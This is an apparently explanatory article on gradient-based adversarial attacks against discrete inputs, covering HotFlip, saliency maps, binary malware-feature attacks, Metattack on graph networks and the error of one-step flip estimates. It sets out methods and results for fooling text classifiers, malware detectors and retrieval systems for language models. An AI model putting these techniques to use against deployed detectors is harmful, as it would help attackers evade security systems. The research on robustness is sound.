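# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on discrete inputs and the error of one-step estimates

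## Discrete inputs, gradients and the one-step sign attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although it still resembles the original. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts work from 2004 on spam filters among the early cases. Much of the later research dealt with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice.

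Text allows no such shift. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, which a classifier labelled as world news with 57% confidence. When the d of "mood" was changed to a capital P, the classifier labelled the item as science and technology with 95% confidence. The change looks like a typo to a reader, but it is also a jump, because no letter lies a hundredth of the way from d to P. Inputs are called discrete when their parts can take only separate values, such as letters, words, categories, or edges that are present or absent in a graph (a set of nodes with links between them). A jump from one of these values to another is called a flip.

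To search methodically for damaging flips, an attacker needs a number that rises as the model does worse, called the loss, J. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it.

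The gradient of the loss, ∇J, is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. If the third slope is 0.8, then raising the third number by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0008. Attackers favor gradients because backpropagation, the procedure also used to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the model, however many numbers the input has.

### How words, categories and edges become numbers

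In a vocabulary of four words (cat, dog, good, bad), the one-hot vector for "good" is (0, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 at the chosen word and 0 everywhere else. A text of 30 words is a sequence of 30 such vectors. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. A language model multiplies each one-hot vector by a table of learned numbers that has one row per word. This picks out the word's row, called its embedding, and all later steps in the model work on embeddings.

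Categories in a data table work the same way. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks on network-traffic classifiers, splits the feature "protocol type" into three binary columns for tcp, udp and icmp. Numbering them instead (tcp = 1, udp = 2, icmp = 3) would put udp halfway between the other two, which is meaningless. But a connection has only one protocol, so a combination such as (1, 1, 0) is invalid, and the study filters out examples that break this rule. A category with many values also becomes many columns, and *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that this markedly affects how sparse an attack's changes are. Some attacks map categories to embeddings instead, as *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes.

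A graph with N nodes is usually encoded as an adjacency matrix, an N-by-N table whose entry in row u and column v is 1 if an edge joins nodes u and v and 0 otherwise. If edges have no direction, each edge fills two entries, and adding or removing it changes both. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) adds a second 0/1 table for the properties of the nodes. In one of its datasets, the nodes are scientific papers and each property records whether a particular word occurs in the abstract.

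A discrete input can't change by a tiny amount, but the loss still has a gradient with respect to it because the formula inside the network is ordinary arithmetic on real numbers. In a graph convolutional network, the type of model Zügner and colleagues attack, each node's new vector is a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, and the weights come from the adjacency matrix. The sum can still be computed if an entry in that matrix is 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. Similarly, multiplying the embedding table by a vector that is 0.7 "good" and 0.3 "bad" gives a blend of two rows, which the later layers process like any other row. The loss therefore has a value at every in-between point and a slope at the valid ones. Zügner and colleagues write that gradients are undefined for discrete data, which is true of the set of valid graphs but not of the network's formula, and they themselves differentiate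 a simplified model with respect to its 0/1 node features. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) describes its attack as treating a word "temporarily" as a continuous vector in order to take the gradient.

Values between valid inputs don't correspond to any text, since no text contains a word that is 70% "good". Ordinary training never gives the model such inputs, so nothing constrains how the loss behaves between valid ones.

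### The one-step sign attack

For images the gradient leads to an attack almost at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), here the one-step sign attack:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, this step would raise it as much as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε, and the rise would equal ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

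They argue that so small a change does so much harm because an image has so many pixels. Consider a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. The attack raises the score by ε·m·n. The limit ε on the change to each input doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the effect on the score grows with n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 10.5, although each input contributes only 0.00007 on average.

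It is also reasonable to rely on a slope measured at one point when the inputs are pixels, because the changes can be very small. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, and the paper's best-known demonstration uses an ε of 0.007, the size of the image's smallest bit after conversion to the network's scale. The slope is unlikely to change much over so short a distance. For a smooth function, the error of a straight-line prediction shrinks with the square of the step, so making ε ten times smaller reduces the error roughly a hundredfold but the gain only tenfold.

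On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a sign-attack step of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. For logistic regression, a model with a single weighted sum, the attack is exact, meaning it finds the most damaging change within the limit. It raised the error on telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are less linear than these results might suggest. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of linear pieces and found that an image and its attacked version generally lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. The attack evidently works without the loss being truly linear, as long as the slopes are right often enough across thousands of pixels.

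MNIST illustrates a problem with attacking discrete inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues note that its pixels are essentially binary, ink or no ink, and justify their large ε of 0.25 on the ground that people can still read the digits. But a change of 0.25 leaves a blank pixel at 0.25 or less and an inked pixel at 0.75 or more, so a system that first rounded each pixel to ink or no ink would undo every change.

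### The same step on a 0/1 vector

Suppose a malware detector takes three yes-or-no features: whether a program opens a network connection, writes files, and uses the camera. The program at hand only writes files, so x = (0, 1, 0). Let the gradient be (0.8, 0.3, −0.5). With ε = 0.1 the one-step sign attack gives

x' = (0.1, 1.1, −0.1)

and no such program exists. Rounding to the nearest valid values gives back (0, 1, 0), the original. A larger step does not repair this: with ε = 1 the result is (1, 2, −1), in which only the first entry is valid.

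A valid flip changes an entry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so its length is always 1 and each entry can move in only one direction. Here the gradient favours raising the second feature, which is already 1, and lowering the third, which is already 0, so only the first feature is worth flipping. The prediction for that flip assumes that the slope of 0.8, measured at 0, holds all the way to 1, and the attacker cannot take a shorter step to make the prediction safer.

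The sign function also discards the sizes of the slopes. This is harmless when the attacker may change every pixel, but it is a serious problem when the attacker may change only two words out of thirty and must know which two. Graphs also pose a problem of scale. One of the citation networks that Zügner and colleagues use has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so its adjacency matrix has about 7.9 million entries, and all but some 16,000 of them are 0. Adding a gradient to that matrix could turn nearly every entry into a fraction. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) makes discrete changes instead of using the plain gradient update.

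The values also have no natural ordering that could define a "small" change. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of replacing a program's WriteFile call with either ReadFile, a different operation on the same medium, or RegSetValueEx, a similar operation on a different medium. Neither is clearly the smaller change. An attacker can instead measure the size of a change by counting flips.

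### The attacker's problem

Counting gives the problem its usual form. From all valid inputs x' that differ from x by at most k flips, choose the one with the highest loss:

maximise J(x') subject to x' valid and flips(x, x') ≤ k

The number k is the budget, and its exact meaning varies between papers. Ebrahimi and colleagues allow changes to at most 10% of a document's characters. Zügner and colleagues count edge flips and feature flips together, and in their main experiments they allow two more flips than the attacked node has edges. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) writes the limit as twice the budget, because an undirected edge occupies two matrix entries, and gives 5% of a graph's edges as the usual maximum.

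Limiting the number of flips does not limit the change in meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" takes one flip, but a sentiment classifier should change its answer as a result. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the count with a distance that suits the domain. For DNA, the distance is zero if the substitutions leave the resulting protein unchanged and infinite otherwise. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can instead minimise a loss measured against that answer. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) formulates the problem this way for text models, as a search for a short inserted string that minimises the total loss over a set of inputs, with a limit on the string's length or vocabulary.

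The number of options rules out trying them all. A text of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a vocabulary of 32,500 has 32,500³⁰ possible versions, about 10¹³⁵. With the 50,265 tokens of RoBERTa-large, the language model that *A Bayesian approach for prompt optimization in pre-trained language models* (2023) gives as an example, the count is about 10¹⁴¹. A small budget helps less than one might hope:

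| Tokens replaced | Possible texts | Time at 1,000 model runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 975,000 | 16 minutes |
| 2 | about 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 15 years |
| 3 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 million years |

Testing all single flips is feasible but slow. For combinations of flips, the attacker has to guess which ones to test and cannot rely on adding up the single results, because the effect of two flips together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The attacker can use a gradient to estimate the effects of all 975,000 single flips after one forward and one backward pass, with some error.

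### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Authors draw these boundaries differently. NIST lists attacks that use the model's confidence scores under black-box, while Rosenberg and colleagues call them grey-box. In practice, these labels matter less than what the attacker can compute. An attacker with access to the scores can measure the exact effect of a flip by running the model again, but this takes one query per flip, and a cloud service may charge for each query. An attacker without the parameters can also train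 a surrogate model and use its gradients to create examples, which often fool the real target too.

An evasion attack changes the input to a model that has already been trained. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn from the altered data. In graph problems, the nodes to be classified usually sit in the same graph as the labelled ones, so flipping an edge changes both the test input and the data used in any retraining. Zügner and colleagues test both kinds of attack, first keeping the model's parameters fixed and then retraining on the altered graph.

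The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and studies set that goal differently. Ebrahimi and colleagues count a success only if the classifier predicts a wrong class with confidence at or above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, their strongest search succeeded on more than 90% of texts. Goodfellow and colleagues report the error rate on attacked inputs, which can include inputs the model would have got wrong anyway. Zügner and colleagues report the share of target nodes the model still classifies correctly, so a low figure means a strong attack.

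The classification margin shows how close a failed attack came to succeeding, which a success rate does not. It is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes. If the correct class has probability 0.6 and the others have 0.3 and 0.1, the margin is 0.3. If an attack changes these to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, the margin falls to −0.2. A negative margin means the model is wrong. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the probability of the correct class after the attack minus its probability before. Under that definition, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 also gives −0.2, even though the model is still right.

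## Turning a gradient into a valid change

To choose a discrete change from a gradient, the attacker needs a rule that ranks only moves between allowed values. Researchers have devised such rules for words, binary features and graph edges. The early rules use little more than the signs of the gradient's components, while most later ones also use their magnitudes.

### Matching signs over a dictionary

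*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a recurrent network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. This one had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack starts from the gradient of the score for the class the network currently predicts, taken with respect to the embedding of each word in the review.

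Only 10,000 points in the 128-dimensional space are words, so the attacker can't just move each number against its slope. Papernot and colleagues instead look for the word closest to the right direction. For a word x in the review and each dictionary word z, they compare the signs of the 128 differences x − z with the signs of the 128 slopes. Where the slope is positive, raising the number favors the current class, so the attacker wants a z with a lower number there, which makes x − z positive too. The attacker replaces x with the word that has the fewest mismatched signs, runs the model and, if the class has not changed, moves on to another word in the review.

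The output is always a sequence of dictionary words. Each replacement requires one model run and 1.28 million sign comparisons (10,000 words times 128 numbers), which are quick to compute.

The attack changed the predicted class of all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent", and the model classified the ungrammatical result as positive. The network had classified the original training reviews perfectly but got only 78.21% of unseen reviews right. Nothing stopped the attack from changing a review's real sentiment, and nine strongly positive words may well do that. The algorithm also has no rule for choosing which word to replace next, because the number of matching signs is a poor predictor of a replacement's effect.

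### Sign and rounding rules for binary features

For a feature x that is 0 or 1, the predicted change in loss from a flip is g(1 − 2x), where g is the slope and the factor (1 − 2x) is +1 when x is 0 and −1 when x is 1. If the product is negative, as for two of the three features in the earlier malware example, the flip is predicted to lower the loss, so the attack can't use it. If positive and negative slopes are equally common, this rules out half of the flips.

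An attacker has even fewer valid changes to choose from when the input is malware. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes each Windows program by 22,761 binary features, one for each operating system function that a program might call. The attacker may add calls but never remove any, because removing a call the program needs might break it. The attacker therefore leaves every 1 unchanged, and only a 0 with a positive slope is worth changing.

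They compare four ways of using the gradient, each with 50 steps:

- **Deterministic rounding** lets the features take fractional values for a while. At each step, every feature moves by 0.02 in the direction of its slope's sign and stays between 0 and 1. After the last step, features above a fixed threshold become 1, the others become 0, and the program's original calls are put back. Fifty steps of 0.02 are just enough to carry a feature from 0 to 1.
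- **Random rounding** takes the same steps but draws a separate threshold for each feature, so a feature that ends at 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7.
- **Bit gradient ascent** stays on valid inputs throughout. At each step it flips every feature whose predicted effect is at least the root-mean-square slope, that is, the length of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of features. With the gradient (0.8, 0.3, −0.5) from the earlier three-feature example, this threshold is 0.57, so only the first feature passes.
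- **Bit coordinate ascent** flips only the feature with the largest predicted effect at each step.

The last two methods return the visited program with the highest loss, and the rounding methods return the altered program only if its loss exceeds the original's. Each method needs about 50 forward and backward passes. Scoring every possible single addition exactly could take more than 22,000 forward passes for one step.

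Al-Dujaili and colleagues measured how often malware got past the detector before and after retraining it on attacked programs. The table includes an older attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the detector's "benign" output instead of the loss.

| Attack | Evasion, ordinary detector | Evasion, detector trained on bit coordinate ascent | Evasion, detector trained on random rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
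| None | 8.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 99.7% | 99.5% | 7.0% |
| Random rounding | 99.7% | 99.5% | 5.9% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 99.7% | 91.8% | 5.9% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 41.7% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Grosse and colleagues' method | 99.7% | 98.6% | 35.0% |

The 99.7% figures come from attacks with no limit on the number of flips. The rounding methods can add thousands of calls at once, while bit coordinate ascent can add at most 50, so the comparison doesn't show that one-at-a-time selection uses the gradient badly. The way bit coordinate ascent is defined may also limit its success. If removing an original call has the largest predicted effect, the method flips that feature and then restores it. This leaves the program unchanged, so the next gradient is the same and the search makes no further progress.

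### Saliency maps

A loss combines all the classes into one number. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, keep the classes apart. Their attack, known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), uses the Jacobian, a table with the slope of every output with respect to every input feature. The attacker picks a wrong class t as the target and gives each feature i a score for being raised:

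score(i) = (slope of output t) × |sum of the slopes of all other outputs|

A feature scores 0 if raising it would lower the target's output or raise the sum of the other outputs. A mirrored version of the score applies to lowering a feature.

Few single features meet both conditions, so the attack on images of digits searches for pairs of pixels. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and another has slopes of −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails because its slope for the other classes is slightly positive, and the second fails because its slope for the target is negative. Added together, their slopes are 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions and give a score of about 26.6.

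The example only makes sense if the outputs are logits, the raw class scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. Probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes lose whatever the target gains. The two conditions would then be the same, and the score would be the square of the target's slope. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the original attack used logits and that Carlini and Wagner later switched to probabilities.

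After choosing a pair of pixels, the attacker raises both by the full brightness range, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the limit on changed pixels is reached. Each pixel goes to its maximum in one move, like a binary flip, although the images are continuous. On MNIST, the attack made the network predict the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

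The method took Papernot and colleagues less than a second per image, but *Adversarial Examples* calls it very slow. The number of features could explain much of the difference, since 784 pixels form about 307,000 pairs but the 22,761 malware features would form 259 million.

### The HotFlip estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip to score the replacement of one character or word by another. Suppose a position currently holds the value a, and the attacker considers b instead. The flip adds a vector v to the input, with −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b and 0 everywhere else. The straight-line approximation of the loss is

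J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v

and since v has only two nonzero entries, the product reduces to

estimated change in loss = g_b − g_a

where g_a and g_b are the gradient's entries for a and b at that position. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss between the two values.

Take the text "good dog" and the four-word vocabulary used earlier, with these made-up gradients:

| Position | cat | dog | good | bad |
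|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now "good"): gradient | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1: estimate after subtracting 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 (now "dog"): gradient | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2: estimate after subtracting −0.6 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.9 |

The largest raw gradient, 1.2, belongs to "bad" in position 1, but the best estimated flip is to "cat" in position 2, which gains 1.0. An attacker who didn't subtract the current word's gradient would change the wrong word. The subtraction doesn't affect the order of candidates within a position, because each loses the same amount, but it is essential for comparing candidates across positions. Each position always holds exactly one word, so a flip removes as much from one entry as it adds to another. If all the gradient entries at a position were 5 higher, the estimated gain of each flip there would be the same, but that position would move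 to the top of a ranking by raw gradient.

The same estimate can be written with embeddings. If e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two words and ∇_e J is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, then

g_b − g_a = (e_b − e_a) · ∇_e J

The first-order estimate uses the same slopes and embedding differences as sign matching but keeps their sizes, which can reverse the choice of word. Suppose the embedding has three numbers and the slopes of the loss are (2.0, 0.1, 0.1). One candidate word differs from the current word by (−0.5, 0.3, 0.3), and another by (0.5, −0.3, −0.3). Sign matching selects the first because it agrees with the gradient in two signs out of three, while the second agrees in only one. But the estimated effect on the loss is −0.94 for the first word and +0.94 for the second.

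HotFlip's main advantage is that it needs little computation. For a 200-character news item and a 96-character alphabet, one forward and one backward pass replace 19,000 model runs.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses the estimate, in an attack on systems that retrieve documents for a language model. The attack picks a position at random, then ranks the candidates for that position by e_b · ∇_e J. Leaving out the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, because all the candidates would replace the same token. The attack uses the ranking only to make a shortlist, and chooses from it by other tests, including a direct calculation of the loss.

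### Insertions, deletions and several flips at once

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a chain of flips. Suppose the word "cat" occupies four slots, the last one blank. Inserting an r after the c gives "crat", so the second slot changes from a to r, the third from t to a, and the fourth from blank to t. The estimate for the insertion is the sum of the estimates for these three flips. A deletion works the same way with the characters moving left, so turning "cat" into "ct" takes two flips. Longer chains could score higher simply because they have more terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by √(2N), the length of the change vector for N flips. Insertions and deletions also take longer to generate than single flips, by a factor equal to the maximum word length.

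To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial attacks instead of just one. At each step, the attacker computes a new gradient for every text in the beam, scores all possible next changes, and adds each score to the total for the changes that led there. The highest totals form the next beam. For three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃,

score = estimate of c₁ at x₀ + estimate of c₂ at x₁ + estimate of c₃ at x₂

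where x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two changes. The estimates are thus refreshed after every change, although each is still a prediction. With a beam of 10 and 20 changes to a 200-character text, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. The same search with exact losses would need some 3.8 million forward passes.

The main test used beam search, with a beam of 10, to attack a character-level classifier that sorts news items into four topics. HotFlip had a higher success rate than a black-box attack that tried random character changes and kept those that worked. Beam search also beat greedy search, which keeps only one partial attack, and the difference was largest when the attack had to make the classifier confidently wrong. HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average to make the classifier give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5. About 80% of its changes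 were replacements, and it deleted twice as often as it inserted. The median accuracy of crowd workers fell only slightly, from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones.

The authors then retrained the classifier with different kinds of altered text and attacked it again, using character replacements only:

| Training | Error on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
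| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real flips protected the model better than training on embeddings that match no character. The attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts, partly because the training examples came from a faster, weaker search that applied all the top flips from a single gradient.

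Results for whole words were much weaker. Attacking a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. With one or two flips they found 41 successful examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. The estimate ranks candidates quickly, but it can't help if hardly any candidates meet the constraints.

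*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) shows more clearly what the gradient and the beam each contribute. The paper counts the flips needed to change the answer of a toxic-comment detector. Random flipping needed 56.0 flips on average, and HotFlip with a beam of 1 needed 13.8. Widening the beam to 5 reduced this to 4.6, but widening it again to 10 only reduced it to 4.5 and doubled the time per flip.

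Almost all of the beam's benefit came from a few hard comments. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, which the attacker has to disguise one by one. On the other 85%, a beam of 1 needed 2.24 flips on average and a beam of 5 needed 2.18. The overall averages imply that the hard comments took roughly 79 flips with a beam of 1 and 18 with a beam of 5.

### Choosing edges in a graph

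An edge is a binary feature, so the rule for 0/1 inputs applies. The attacker scores each possible edge by multiplying its entry in the adjacency matrix's gradient by (1 − 2a), where a is the current entry in the adjacency matrix. A high score favors adding the edge if it is absent and removing it if it is present. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* instead describes this filter as setting the score to 0 wherever the gradient's sign doesn't match the possible change.

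*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, whose method later authors call Metattack, applies this rule to poisoning, so the relevant loss is the one after training on the altered graph. Each training step subtracts a multiple of a gradient from the parameters. These steps are differentiable, so backpropagation can run through all of them to the adjacency matrix. The resulting gradient is called a meta-gradient.

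The attack takes the graph, the known labels and a surrogate model. For each change, it trains the surrogate for 100 steps, computes the meta-gradient and scores every pair of nodes. It then adds or removes the edge between the highest-scoring pair that meets the constraints. For example, no node may lose its last edge, and the distribution of edges per node may change only slightly. The strongest version measures the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the surrogate's predicted labels.

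On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, a budget of 5% of the edges allows about 400 flips, each requiring a training run. This takes a lot of computation, and the exact meta-gradient also requires keeping the whole training history in memory. But exact scoring would require retraining the model for each of 3.9 million node pairs to choose a single flip.

The table gives the error rates of a graph convolutional network trained on the altered graphs. Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

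| Attack with 5% of edges | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary gradient, trained parameters held fixed | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Random flips guided by the true classes | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Metattack | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

With the same rule for choosing edges, the ordinary gradient had almost no effect and did worse than the random method, which adds edges only between classes and removes them only within classes. Another experiment on Cora-ML suggests why. A model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and still 83% accurate on one with a quarter of the edges altered. A model trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even when tested on the clean graph. Most of the damage happens during training, which the ordinary gradient leaves out.

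### Why gradient attacks add edges between classes

Several researchers noticed that gradient attacks on graphs add far more edges than they remove. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain this with a simplified model in which a node's neighbors vote on its class. If n₁ neighbors belong to the correct class and n₂ to another, the confidence in the correct class is

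p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

An attacker can lower p by adding an edge to the other class or removing one to the correct class. For a very small change in an edge's weight, adding lowers p at a rate of n₁/(n₁ + n₂)² and removing lowers it at a rate of n₂/(n₁ + n₂)², so adding is more effective whenever the correct class has the majority. With three correct neighbors and one other (n₁ = 3, n₂ = 1), p is 0.75 and the rates are 0.19 and 0.06. Adding a whole edge brings p down to 0.60, and removing one brings it down to 0.67. Adding is still better, but by less than the difference in rates. If all the neighbors belong to the correct class, removing one leaves p at 1, while adding an edge to another class still lowers it.

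On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Metattack's flips added edges between classes and 9.4% added edges within a class, while 15.3% removed edges within a class and 3.9% removed edges between classes. The high share of additions doesn't show a preference for adding, because only 7,981 of the 3.9 million node pairs have an edge, so 99.8% of random flips would be additions. Relative to the number available, Metattack removed existing edges over 100 times as often as it added absent ones. About 88% of the added edges joined different classes, which is only slightly above the maximum of 86% expected for randomly chosen pairs in a network with seven classes.

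Liu and colleagues have firmer evidence from their own attack, which uses a surrogate that better preserves the differences between nodes. They found that homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, stayed close to its lowest possible level at each step, which means nearly every flip added an edge between classes.

They then penalised the attack for lowering homophily. On the citation network Cora, their unrestricted attack cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 81.7% to 68.7% and homophily from 0.744 to 0.702. Under the tightest restriction, homophily fell only to 0.727 and accuracy to 72.9%, so the attack kept about two thirds of its effect on accuracy. The random method in the Metattack comparison followed the pattern by design but did little harm, which suggests that the choice of nodes to connect matters more than the pattern.

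## Why the one-step estimate goes wrong

A flip moves a feature from one allowed value to another, but the one-step estimate uses only the slope at the starting value. The estimate is exact if the slope stays constant between the two values, but changes in the slope introduce error.

### The size of the error

Take a 0/1 feature that is now 0, keep everything else fixed, and let J(t) be the loss when the feature has the value t. The exact effect of the flip is the slope added up over the whole interval:

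J(1) − J(0) = ∫₀¹ J′(t) dt

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* writes the effect of an edge flip in this form and objects that earlier attacks treat the slope as if it kept its starting value, J′(0). The exact effect minus the estimate is then

∫₀¹ [J′(t) − J′(0)] dt = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) J″(t) dt

where J″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The weight (1 − t) is there because early curvature matters for longer. A bend at 0.1 alters the slope over the remaining nine tenths of the way, while a bend at 0.9 alters it only over the last tenth. If the curvature never exceeds M in size, the error is at most M/2. The same limit applies to a flip from 1 to 0, for which the estimate is −J′(1).

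Swapping word a for word b moves the input along a straight line between two embeddings, and the length of that line now matters. Let L be a number such that the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Then

|exact effect − estimate| ≤ (L/2) · ‖e_b − e_a‖²

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) express the error of a word swap in the same quadratic form. They also warn that even synonyms can lie far apart in the embedding space.

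In an image attack, a smaller step shrinks this error faster than it shrinks the gain. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the one-step sign attack comes within order ε² of the best possible attack. For a pixel with slope g and curvature M, the error is at most εM/(2|g|) of the predicted gain, compared with M/(2|g|) for a full flip. With ε = 0.007, this bound is 143 times smaller for the pixel than for the flip. Changing many pixels at once doesn't remove this advantage, because the error bound (L/2)·‖change‖² and the predicted gain both grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

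The one-step estimate has no error in some models. The simplified graph model that Zügner and colleagues attack is linear in the nodes' 0/1 properties, as long as the same wrong class remains the closest competitor. They therefore compute the loss after a property flip by adding the size of the slope to the current loss. The model isn't linear in the edges, so they derived a separate formula for the exact effect of each edge flip.

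### Saturation and kinks

A function saturates when it flattens out, so that its slope is close to zero even though a larger move would change its value a lot. Suppose a model's output depends on one feature through

f(x) = sigmoid(8x − 4) = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8x))

This function is 0.018 at 0 and 0.982 at 1, so the flip raises it by 0.964. The slope at 0 is only 0.141, so the one-step estimate is about a seventh of the true change. Most of the rise happens around x = 0.5, where the slope is 2. The slope at 1 is also 0.141, so the estimate for the opposite flip is too small by the same factor.

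The bound is much larger than the error here. The function's curvature peaks at about 6.2, so M/2 is 3.1, while the error is 0.82. The curve bends upward in the first half of the interval and downward in the second, so the two contributions to the error partly cancel.

The loss also saturates when a model is confident. For a classifier with two classes, let z be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 9, its slope with respect to z is −0.00012. If a flip lowers z by 12, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0015, but the loss rises to 3.05. The prediction is about 2,000 times too small, even if z is a linear function of the input.

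Many networks also contain kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The ReLU function, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, point out that ReLU(x) rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, although the computed gradient at 0 is 0. That gradient is a software convention, because ReLU has no defined slope at 0. But the same problem occurs with ReLU(x − 0.5), whose slope at x = 0 is well defined. The slope there is 0, yet changing x from 0 to 1 raises the function by 0.5.

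In a network, this means a hidden unit that is off for the current input adds nothing to the gradient. If a flip would switch the unit on, the estimate leaves out everything the unit would then contribute. The bounds above don't cover this case because the slope jumps at a kink, so neither M nor L is finite. The error of a 0/1 flip still can't exceed the largest difference between the starting slope and any slope along the way, but this is a cruder bound.

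### Overshoot

Saturation makes the estimate too small. The estimate can also be too large, or have the wrong sign, if the slope of the loss changes sign before the jump ends. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the loss ½(e − 1)², where e is a one-dimensional embedding whose current value is 0. The slope there is −1, and L is 1.

| Candidate's embedding | Predicted change | Exact change | Error | Bound on the error |
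|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | +1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The estimate ranks the word at 3 first, but choosing that word makes the loss worse. The best choice is the word at 1, which the estimate ranks last. Because the curvature is constant, its contributions to the error don't cancel, and each error equals its bound.

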